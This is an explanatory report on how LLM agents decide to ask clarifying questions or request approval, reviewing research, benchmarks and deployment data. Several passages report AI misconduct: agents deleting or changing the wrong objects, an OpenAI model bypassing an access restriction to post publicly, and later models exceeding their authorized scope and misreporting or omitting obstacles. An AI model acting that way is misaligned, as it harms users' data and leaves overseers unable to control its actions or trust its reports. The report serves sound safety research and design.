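*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a prompt to separate an agent's doubt about whether its next action is right from its doubt about what the user wants. An agent that can't find a product on a shopping site should search again, but it should ask if the user never gave a size. The paper reports better results than existing approaches with several models. Its tests, set in a simulated shop and household, leave information out of half the tasks and score whether the agent flags those tasks. The scores reflect needless questions as well as missed ones, but they don't measure whether the agent can word a useful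 question.

Checking for gaps before starting the work also misses those that only appear later, such as most of the gaps Claude Opus 4.6 found in HiL-Bench's database tasks.

### Choosing which question to ask

Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up the old reports". The agent is unsure about three details:

- **Delete or archive.** It thinks there is an 80% chance that the user wants the reports deleted and a 20% chance that they should go into an archive. Deleting reports the user wanted to keep loses 30. Archiving reports the user wanted deleted loses 6.
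- **The age limit.** "Old" could equally well mean over one year or over two. A wrong limit loses 3.
- **The archive folder's name.** Four names are equally likely, and a wrong one loses 0.4.

Deleting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 30 = 6 and archiving has one of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. Without an answer, the agent should therefore archive the reports, even though the user probably wants them deleted. If each question costs 1 and the three details are treated separately, the questions have these values:

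| Question | Expected loss without an answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or archive? | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| One year or two? | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Which folder name? | 0.3 | −0.7 |

The agent should ask about deletion first, even though it is least sure of the folder name. The name accounts for 2 bits of uncertainty, the age limit for 1 and deletion for about 0.7. Ranking the questions by value reverses this order. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that choosing questions by how much they reduce uncertainty is a special case of their method, in which certainty is the only goal and asking carries no penalty.

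Suri and colleagues built a similar calculation into an agent they call SAGE-Agent:

1. A language model lists possible tool calls and marks any detail it doesn't know.
2. The software scores each call. An unknown detail with four possible values, for instance, multiplies the score by one quarter.
3. The model writes possible questions. For each one, the software calculates how much the reply would be expected to raise the score of the best call.
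4. It subtracts a penalty if the agent has already asked about the same detail.
5. The agent asks the best question, or acts if no question would help enough.

Suppose a user asks the agent to call "Alex from work" and has two contacts named Alex, only one of whom has a work number. Only one call is possible, so the agent has no reason to ask which Alex the user means. The following results are for GPT-4o.

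| Method | Correct calls, ambiguous requests | Questions, ambiguous requests | Questions, complete requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question tool | 43% | 2.68 | 2.15 |
| Prompt to look for ambiguity first | 54% | 2.07 | 2.14 |
| Questions chosen by uncertainty about the answer | 46% | 3.42 | 2.94 |
| Question tool and tool requirements | 56% | 2.56 | 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 60% | 1.39 | 1.08 |

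The 7–39% gain in correct calls given in the abstract is relative. Compared with the best alternative, the gain is 4 points, which could be chance with 213 ambiguous requests and widely varying scores. The drop from 2.56 to 1.39 questions is much too large to be chance, so the method's clearest benefit is fewer interruptions. But it still asked roughly one question per request when nothing was missing.

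A more basic weakness of SAGE-Agent's calculation is that it treats every wrong call as equally bad, so a misnamed folder counts the same as a deleted report. Dong and colleagues' method takes the stakes into account, but a language model has to estimate them.

Developers can also use such scores in training. Suri and colleagues rewarded a model more for asking when its best tool call was doubtful, and more for acting when that call was nearly certain. On a test of whether to call a tool, ask, decline or answer directly, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2%, compared with 55.0% under an ordinary reward. These figures come from the best of three runs. The reward doesn't measure the quality of the question, so a vague question can score as high as a precise one.

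*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) addresses this by rewarding questions for how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. It argues that models otherwise fall back on generic, safe questions. If the agent asks about the old reports, "Can you tell me more about what you need?", the user might only reply, "Just tidy them up", which leaves the agent as uncertain as before.

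### Training on what happens after the question

Zhang and colleagues addressed the raters' blind spot by simulating the rest of the conversation. For an ambiguous question about "football", they simulated users who meant different sports. Each user replied to the model's clarifying question, and the model then answered. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. If a direct answer did as well as a clarifying question, the training favoured the direct answer.

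They tested the method on 1,960 factual questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The score is F1, applied here to the answers that the simulated users expected. These are the results for Llama 3:

| Training | How often it asked | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | Never | 24.8 |
| Examples of clarifying questions | Always | 31.5 |
| Examples, then ratings of single replies | Always | 30.9 |
| Examples, then simulated later turns | Always | 36.5 |
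| Simulated later turns, with a choice to answer or ask | 57% of the time | 29.1 |

Simulating later turns improved Llama 3's questions, but rating single replies did not. Most of the gain over answering directly came from a model that asked every time. When the model could choose whether to ask, it asked 43% fewer questions and kept only about a third of the gain.

Asking also helped with unambiguous questions, which suggests that the simulated user's replies sometimes contained hints. The simulated user had access to the expected answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained it word for word, but this check could miss less direct clues.

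In the Llama 2 experiments, a separate model that only decided whether to ask agreed with people's labels of ambiguity more often than the main model did (59% against 54%), but the final answers were slightly worse. A question can be ambiguous without being worth clarifying, for instance if the model wouldn't know the answer under any reading.

*STaR-GATE* was an earlier attempt at this kind of training, for everyday requests such as a pasta recipe. GPT-4 saw a description of an invented user and wrote an ideal reply. A smaller model, which couldn't see the description, held ten practice conversations of up to three turns with a simulated user. Andukuri and colleagues kept the conversation that made the ideal reply most likely and trained the smaller model on it. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original's on 72% of tasks. When they trained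 the model only on its questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions.

*CollabLLM* simulates the next few turns of a conversation and rewards a reply for the quality of the final result, with a penalty for the amount of text and a bonus for engagement. Compared with Llama-3.1-8B prompted to ask questions, the same model trained this way raised the share of code that passed from 11.0% to 13.0% and maths accuracy from 12.5% to 16.5%. These absolute gains are small, and the paper's headline gain of 18.5% is an average of relative gains.

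Wu and colleagues then tested the coding version on a different task, answering questions about a passage of text. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, while GPT-4o did so on 15%. But it also asked needlessly on 28% of the clear questions, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. If a tenth of users' questions were ambiguous, about 17% of its clarifying questions would be necessary.

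Users sometimes leave out requirements that the agent has no reason to suspect. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, used professional writing tasks and hid the recommended procedure and the required format from the model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of 1 for any question whose answer drew on the hidden text and 0 for any other. When the model could ask up to five questions, its final documents met 65% of the requirements, compared with 50% before training. Training it to imitate written conversations instead lowered the score to 46%.

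This reward doesn't penalize extra questions, so it does little to discourage the model from asking as many as the limit allows. Trinh and colleagues' reward is less likely to have this problem because it subtracts points for irrelevant and repeated questions.

It is also unclear how useful the trained model's questions are to users. For a plan to teach maths to seven-year-olds, OpenAI's o3-mini asked which topics to cover, although the request already listed them. The trained model asked how to create a flexible lesson plan that adapts to pupils' engagement. That question doesn't repeat the request, but a teacher might reasonably expect the assistant to work out the answer. Three annotators preferred the trained model's questions in 62% of comparisons and o3-mini's in 20%. However, they were told to favour questions that inspired new ideas, so their preferences don't establish whether a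 busy user could answer the questions.

### When to ask

Before the work starts, the user is usually still present, and the agent can ask all its questions in one message. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes users who, once an agent is running, switch to something else, which fragments their attention, or stay to watch and wonder whether they are wasting their time. A question during the work interrupts the first group again, and they may not answer it for a while.

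The right time to ask also depends on what is missing. In the tests by Gulati and colleagues, answers about the goal lost their value soonest, while answers about inputs remained useful until about halfway through the task. After the midpoint, supplying any kind of missing information led to worse results than never supplying it. One possible reason is that the agent abandons partly correct work and has too few steps left to redo it.

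These patterns were similar across models that attempted the same tasks, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlations fell to between 0.34 and 0.67 when the comparison included all four models. A developer could therefore use the pattern for a type of task as a starting point, but should check it with each new model.

A sensible routine is to settle the goal before any substantial work, then explore the files, and then ask about any inputs the files don't specify. In the reports example, a retention policy in the same folder might give the age limit. Exploring first would let the agent find that limit without wasting the user's time on a question, and before it deleted any reports that should be kept.

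### Stating an assumption or working while waiting

An agent can also choose the most likely option, tell the user and continue. Suppose the user has already decided whether to delete or archive, and only the age limit is uncertain. A silent guess has an expected loss of 1.5. If the agent states its assumption and the user notices, a wrong limit might result in a loss of 1 instead of 3, because the user can correct it quickly. The expected loss then falls to 0.5, which is less than the loss from asking a separate question.

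This works only if users read the statement. If they notice it half the time, the expected loss is 1, the same as for asking. The agent should therefore state its assumption at the top of its message rather than in a long log. It should also choose the assumption that is easier to correct. If the user wants the reports deleted, the agent should assume two years, since it can delete the one-year-old reports later but may not be able to restore them.

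Combining questions can make asking better than stating an assumption. For example, if the agent is already asking about deletion, the penalty for also asking about the age limit in the same message might be only 0.3.

While an agent waits for a reply, it can do work that is useful whatever the user decides. It could list the reports by age and find duplicates without moving anything. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents, lets independent operations continue while a question is pending. An action that needs the user's consent has to wait. If the wait is cancelled, an action on another machine may still be running, so the agent should check whether anything has changed.

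An agent that keeps working while it waits for a reply risks building too much on one reading of the request. If it spends an hour writing a deletion script and the user wants an archive, the hour is lost. Waiting idle would be better if compute were expensive or every useful next step depended on the reply.

Pu and colleagues propose SIDECAR, a side chat where users can review the agent's decisions and explore related ideas while it works. This could help users notice the agent's assumptions without stopping the run, but not if they have left the screen.

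### Simulated users are too patient

Most of the methods above rely on a language model that plays the user. It replies immediately, has the missing information and answers any number of questions. A model trained with it can learn to ask more questions than real people would tolerate.

An agent trained with a simulated user can also adapt to that simulator's habits. *STaR-GATE*'s win rate was 72% with the simulated user from its training, but peaked at 65% and 62% with two others. Andukuri and colleagues note that those two may have been worse at playing a user. They recommend training with several simulators, which would at least make the agent less dependent on one style of reply.

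The best evidence from real people is Wu and colleagues' study with 201 participants, who wrote documents with one of three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Those who used *CollabLLM* gave their model higher ratings and finished 10.4% faster than those who used the original model. Some still complained that *CollabLLM* asked for information they had already provided. The participants were unusually patient, because the researchers paid them $10 per conversation and required at least eight turns.

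A developer can learn more from an agent's own users by recording whether they answer each question, how long they take and whether the reply changes the agent's next action. If replies to a question almost never change the action, the agent should stop asking it.

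## Deciding when an agent must get approval before it acts

An agent asks a clarifying question to get information, and it requests approval to get authority, the right to do something that affects other people's property, money or work. It can have one without the other. If a user asks it to delete "the old branch" and two branches fit, it has permission to delete one but doesn't know which. If it knows which command would free disk space on a company server, it may still have no right to run it.

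An agent can often find missing information by reading files, and a more capable model will do this better. But the agent can't get authority to act that way, unless it finds a standing instruction from someone entitled to give one. If it asks a person instead, a colleague may be able to say which database is obsolete, but only someone responsible for the database can approve deleting it.

An access-control model from NIST, the US standards agency, decides whether to allow a request based on four attributes: who is acting, what action they want to take, on which object, and in what environment. A user who replies "yes, delete it" has approved the action but may not have specified the object or the environment.

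### A procedure and an example

Before any action that changes something, an agent can go through these steps:

1. Check whether the user asked for the action or whether the task plainly requires it. If neither is true, propose the action and wait.
2. Identify the exact object and environment, using only commands that change nothing. If more than one object still fits, ask.
3. Work out how someone would undo the action and how long that would take. Treat an untested backup as no backup.
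4. Find out who else depends on the object.
5. Estimate the worst loss before anyone noticed a mistake and reversed it.
6. Act if a mistake would be cheap, contained and easy to undo. Otherwise, describe the consequences and ask for approval, unless the user has already approved this exact action knowing what it would do.

Suppose a user who has been testing a web shop tells an agent to delete the "orders" database. The staging environment, a test copy of the shop, has a database of that name with 2,000 invented orders, and the live system has one with 400,000 real orders. The request authorizes a deletion, but the name fits both databases. The agent can inspect both without changing either, and the recent testing suggests that the user means staging. Deleting the live database by mistake would stop the shop and lose every order since the last backup, so the agent should ask even if it is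 98% sure which one the user means.

| Possible action | Did the user ask for it? | Result of a mistake | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| List both databases | The task requires it | None | Act |
| Delete "orders" without knowing which one | Partly | Possible loss of real orders | Ask which one |
| Delete the staging copy after the user has named it | Yes | Someone recreates the test data | Act and report |
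| Delete the staging backups too, to save space | No | Permanent loss | Propose it and wait |
| Delete the live copy after the user has named it | Yes | The shop stops and orders are lost | State the consequences and ask again |

In the third case, the request already authorizes the deletion, so asking again would waste the user's time. The agent might also consider a milder action, such as taking the database offline for a week before deleting it. That would prevent permanent loss, but taking the wrong database offline would still stop the shop.

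When an agent asks for approval, it should state the environment, the number of records, the date of the last change, and whether anyone can restore the data. Cloudscape, a design system from Amazon Web Services, similarly recommends simple authorization for low-risk changes and additional confirmation for serious or irreversible ones. It also recommends telling users clearly beforehand whether they can reverse a change.

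### What UnderspecBench measured

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents keep to the intended target and scope. Its benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 kinds of software operations task, such as deleting old branches, restarting a service or silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour.

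Each task has 32 versions of its instruction, for 2,208 in total. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels) and whether they describe the affected system as contained or as shared or live (two levels). At the vaguer levels, a user might write only "the old one" when several objects fit. The files, the tools and the correct action are the same in all 32 versions.

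The agents worked in isolated containers with confirmation prompts switched off. A program compared the system's state before and after each run to check for two violations. In a wrong-target violation, the agent changed an object other than the intended one. In an over-scope violation, it did something broader or more destructive than necessary, such as clearing a whole cache to remove one file. A run was a safe success if the agent performed the intended action without either violation.

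The five configurations combined three harnesses with three models. In the table, "overstepped" means at least one violation.

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of runs with an action | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
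| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

The agent committed a violation in 27.0–46.3% of all runs and in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which it acted. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives the higher range as the share of all runs. Neither range estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because three-quarters of the instructions did not fully specify the target.

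Safe successes fell most when the target was vague. When agents acted on a fully named target, 67.9% of their runs were safe successes. With the vaguest description, only 8.6% were, and agents changed a wrong object in 75.1% of the runs. Vague wording about the action itself had a smaller effect, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. Naming the exact object is therefore an easy and effective precaution for users, but it isn't sufficient. Even with a fully named target, agents exceeded the scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted.

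Agents hardly became more cautious when more was at stake. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. Refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%. Ji and colleagues also call the rate of asking flat, but with Claude Code it rose from 42.0% to 47.1%, which may be a small real effect. The test was also fairly weak because only the wording of the instruction changed. An agent that inspected the system would have found no difference.

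Ji and colleagues' proposed explanation is that agents ask when they can see a specific missing fact. An agent that finds three old branches can ask which one the user means. A warning that the system is live indicates that a mistake would be serious, but it doesn't give the agent a missing fact to ask about. If that explanation is right, teaching agents to notice missing information won't be enough to make them seek approval.

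The rate of over-scope violations also varied with the kind of system, from 14.4% of runs on tasks such as closing issues to 59.8% on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring. In the last two areas, many objects share one control mechanism, so a change meant for one service can affect others. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved in those areas and allowing full autonomy only where each action changes a single, bounded object.

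They also recommend a harness with a dedicated tool for asking the user, though their results support this less clearly. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, but it overstepped just as often and had fewer safe successes. The extra questions seem to have replaced harmless runs more than harmful ones. Some of those runs might have succeeded if the user had replied, but the benchmark doesn't measure this.

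Two of the three models are small, and current leading models may behave better. The agents may also have taken the autonomous setting as permission to proceed without confirmation, but an agent can't tell from that permission which of several databases to delete.

### How often agents stop in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest public set of figures on this, covering late 2025 and early 2026. It analyses use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and separately about a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its API.

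Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped itself more often than people interrupted it, and the difference grew with task complexity. Most of its stops were to get information or learn the user's preferences rather than to get approval. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons included clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for missing credentials or access (12%), and getting approval before an action (11%).

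Users changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience:

| User's experience | Sessions with full automatic approval | Turns in which the user interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| New | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | 5% (around 10 sessions) |
| Experienced | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the change may just be people adjusting their settings. People who reach 750 sessions probably also trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up early.

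Task difficulty affected supervision in the customer data too. A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. This may be partly because approving each step of a very long task is impractical.

People who interrupted Claude Code did so 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or a correction. An interruption can save hours of misdirected work, but only if the user notices the problem in time. The agent in the PocketOS incident deleted the company's live database in nine seconds, too fast for even an attentive user to stop it.

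These figures don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments. Claude itself classified the data, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary. A complex task also isn't necessarily dangerous. Writing a compiler is hard, but a mistake in it is easy to undo, whereas one simple command can delete a customer list. In these data, Claude asked more often on harder tasks, which is compatible with UnderspecBench's finding that agents barely responded to the possible damage.

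### What developers tell their models

The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes harm an agent may cause by misunderstanding a task from harm it may cause by understanding the task but carrying it out badly. To avoid misunderstanding the task, the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and ask where appropriate. To avoid carrying it out badly, the model should limit side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

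Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks. *Executing Actions with Care*, part of an unofficial and unverified copy of Claude Code's instructions, is more specific about approval. It tells the agent to weigh the minor inconvenience of pausing against the possible harm from lost work or an unintended message, and by default to describe a risky action and ask before taking it. A user can relax this default. Approval for one action doesn't extend to the same action elsewhere, unless the user has put that approval in a lasting instruction file.

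The two approaches overlap but would catch different mistakes. OpenAI's rule about assumptions would stop an agent that wasn't sure which "orders" database the user meant. The rule about repeated approval would stop an agent that had permission on Monday to delete the staging database and was about to delete its replacement on Thursday. Both rely on the model to recognize that the rule applies.

### Two cases at OpenAI

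In July 2026, OpenAI described a model working on a public benchmark with instructions to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's own instructions called for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model followed those instead, bypassing a restriction on outside access. The benchmark's instructions explained how people normally submit results, but they gave the model no authority to override a limit set by the people it was working for.

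OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Publication can therefore be irreversible even when someone can delete the post, so an agent should treat it as irreversible in the third step of the procedure.

Earlier models had given up on the public submission when they couldn't get past the restriction. Their apparent restraint may have been a lack of persistence or ability, in which case it would disappear as models improve. To find out whether an agent respects a limit, a developer has to test the agent in situations where it could exceed that limit.

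After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model. It found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and it trained the new model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it so the user can check the work. When OpenAI replayed some earlier incidents with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more unwanted actions and missed only ones it judged minor. The replay was small, and OpenAI gives no rates. OpenAI also had to keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce needless interruptions.

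The second case shows how difficult the balance is. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled an October launch because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope. It tended to go further than its task allowed without checking back, and in some tests it misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short. One possible explanation is that training that rewards an agent for getting past obstacles might also teach it to treat a missing permission as an obstacle. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause.

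OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, never went beyond the authorized target in a test with difficult or impossible tasks. A good result for one version is therefore weak evidence about how the next will behave, even within the same family.

Later releases have had mixed results. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model released in October, stays within scope more often than its predecessor and is more honest about what blocked it, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it matches GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI is looking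 into why.

Such omissions weaken approval as a safeguard. Suppose an agent has permission to delete the staging database, finds that its own key doesn't work, and uses a colleague's. If it reports only that the database is gone, the user can't object to the borrowed key or stop the agent from using it again.

### Whether people read what they approve

A common objection to asking for approval is that people soon stop reading the requests. The usual evidence is Anthropic's report, which Ji and colleagues cite, that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* argues that the behaviour behind this figure is more nuanced than a complete lack of review.

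The approval rate alone can't show whether users review requests carefully. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests, 50 of them for actions the user wouldn't want. A careful user might refuse all 50 and 20 others. A user who refused 70 requests at random would stop only 3 or 4 of the 50. Both would have approved 93% of the requests. To tell them apart, a developer could record how long users take to reply, or occasionally include a harmless test request that clearly falls outside the task and see who refuses it.

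Experienced users increasingly turn on automatic approval, which is better evidence that the prompts are a burden. The programmer Simon Willison thinks confirmation fatigue is real and doesn't expect people to behave safely when they must click "OK" every few steps. He prefers Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides which actions to block. But he points out that, by Anthropic's figures, auto mode would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of the cases examined.

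Sending fewer approval requests could protect users better if they read each one more carefully. Suppose the software sends 200 requests, two of them for actions that would do serious harm, and the user properly reads one request in ten. The user would catch an average of 0.2 harmful actions. If the software sends only 10 requests, including the two for harmful actions, and the user properly reads nine in ten, the average rises to 1.8.

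A cut of this size may be realistic, because only 0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's customer data appeared irreversible. At that rate, a rule that covered only irreversible actions would require approval for about four of every 500 calls. The rule would also need to cover some reversible actions, such as a change to a live service that affects customers until someone reverses it.

### Limits set in advance

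A limit set in advance can determine whether a whole class of actions needs approval. For example, Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* explains that users can pre-authorize individual functions of the company's agent. Mistral suggests doing this for functions that only read data, and keeping manual approval for deletions and broad changes. It also advises users to review these choices from time to time.

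Granting permission by function is convenient but can be too coarse. A user who always allows "delete database" because the agent keeps cleaning up staging has also allowed it to delete the live database. A better permission also specifies the object and the environment. If the agent's key works only in staging, a wrong guess about "orders" produces an error message instead of deleting the shop's live data. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment or the user's attention. PocketOS didn't have it, because the key its agent found had broad permissions.

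Limits have weaknesses too. They only protect against dangers someone has foreseen. For example, a key restricted to staging won't protect a colleague's unfinished test there. Tight limits also block legitimate work, which tempts users to remove them. And a series of individually permitted steps can add up to a result nobody would have approved, so OpenAI's monitor reviews the whole run.

Individual approval works best for the few actions that are sometimes right but would do serious harm if wrong, so that no fixed limit can correctly allow or block them in every case. In the shop, the agent could read anything in both environments and make changes in staging without asking, but it would have no key to the live database. If a user wanted that database deleted, the agent would prepare the request, and the person responsible would approve it and supply a temporary key for that one operation.

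The agent should check the target again just before it acts, since a database that was idle when someone approved its deletion may be in use by the time the agent starts. If nobody replies to a request for approval, the agent still has no approval, so it should leave the database alone and list the pending request in its report.
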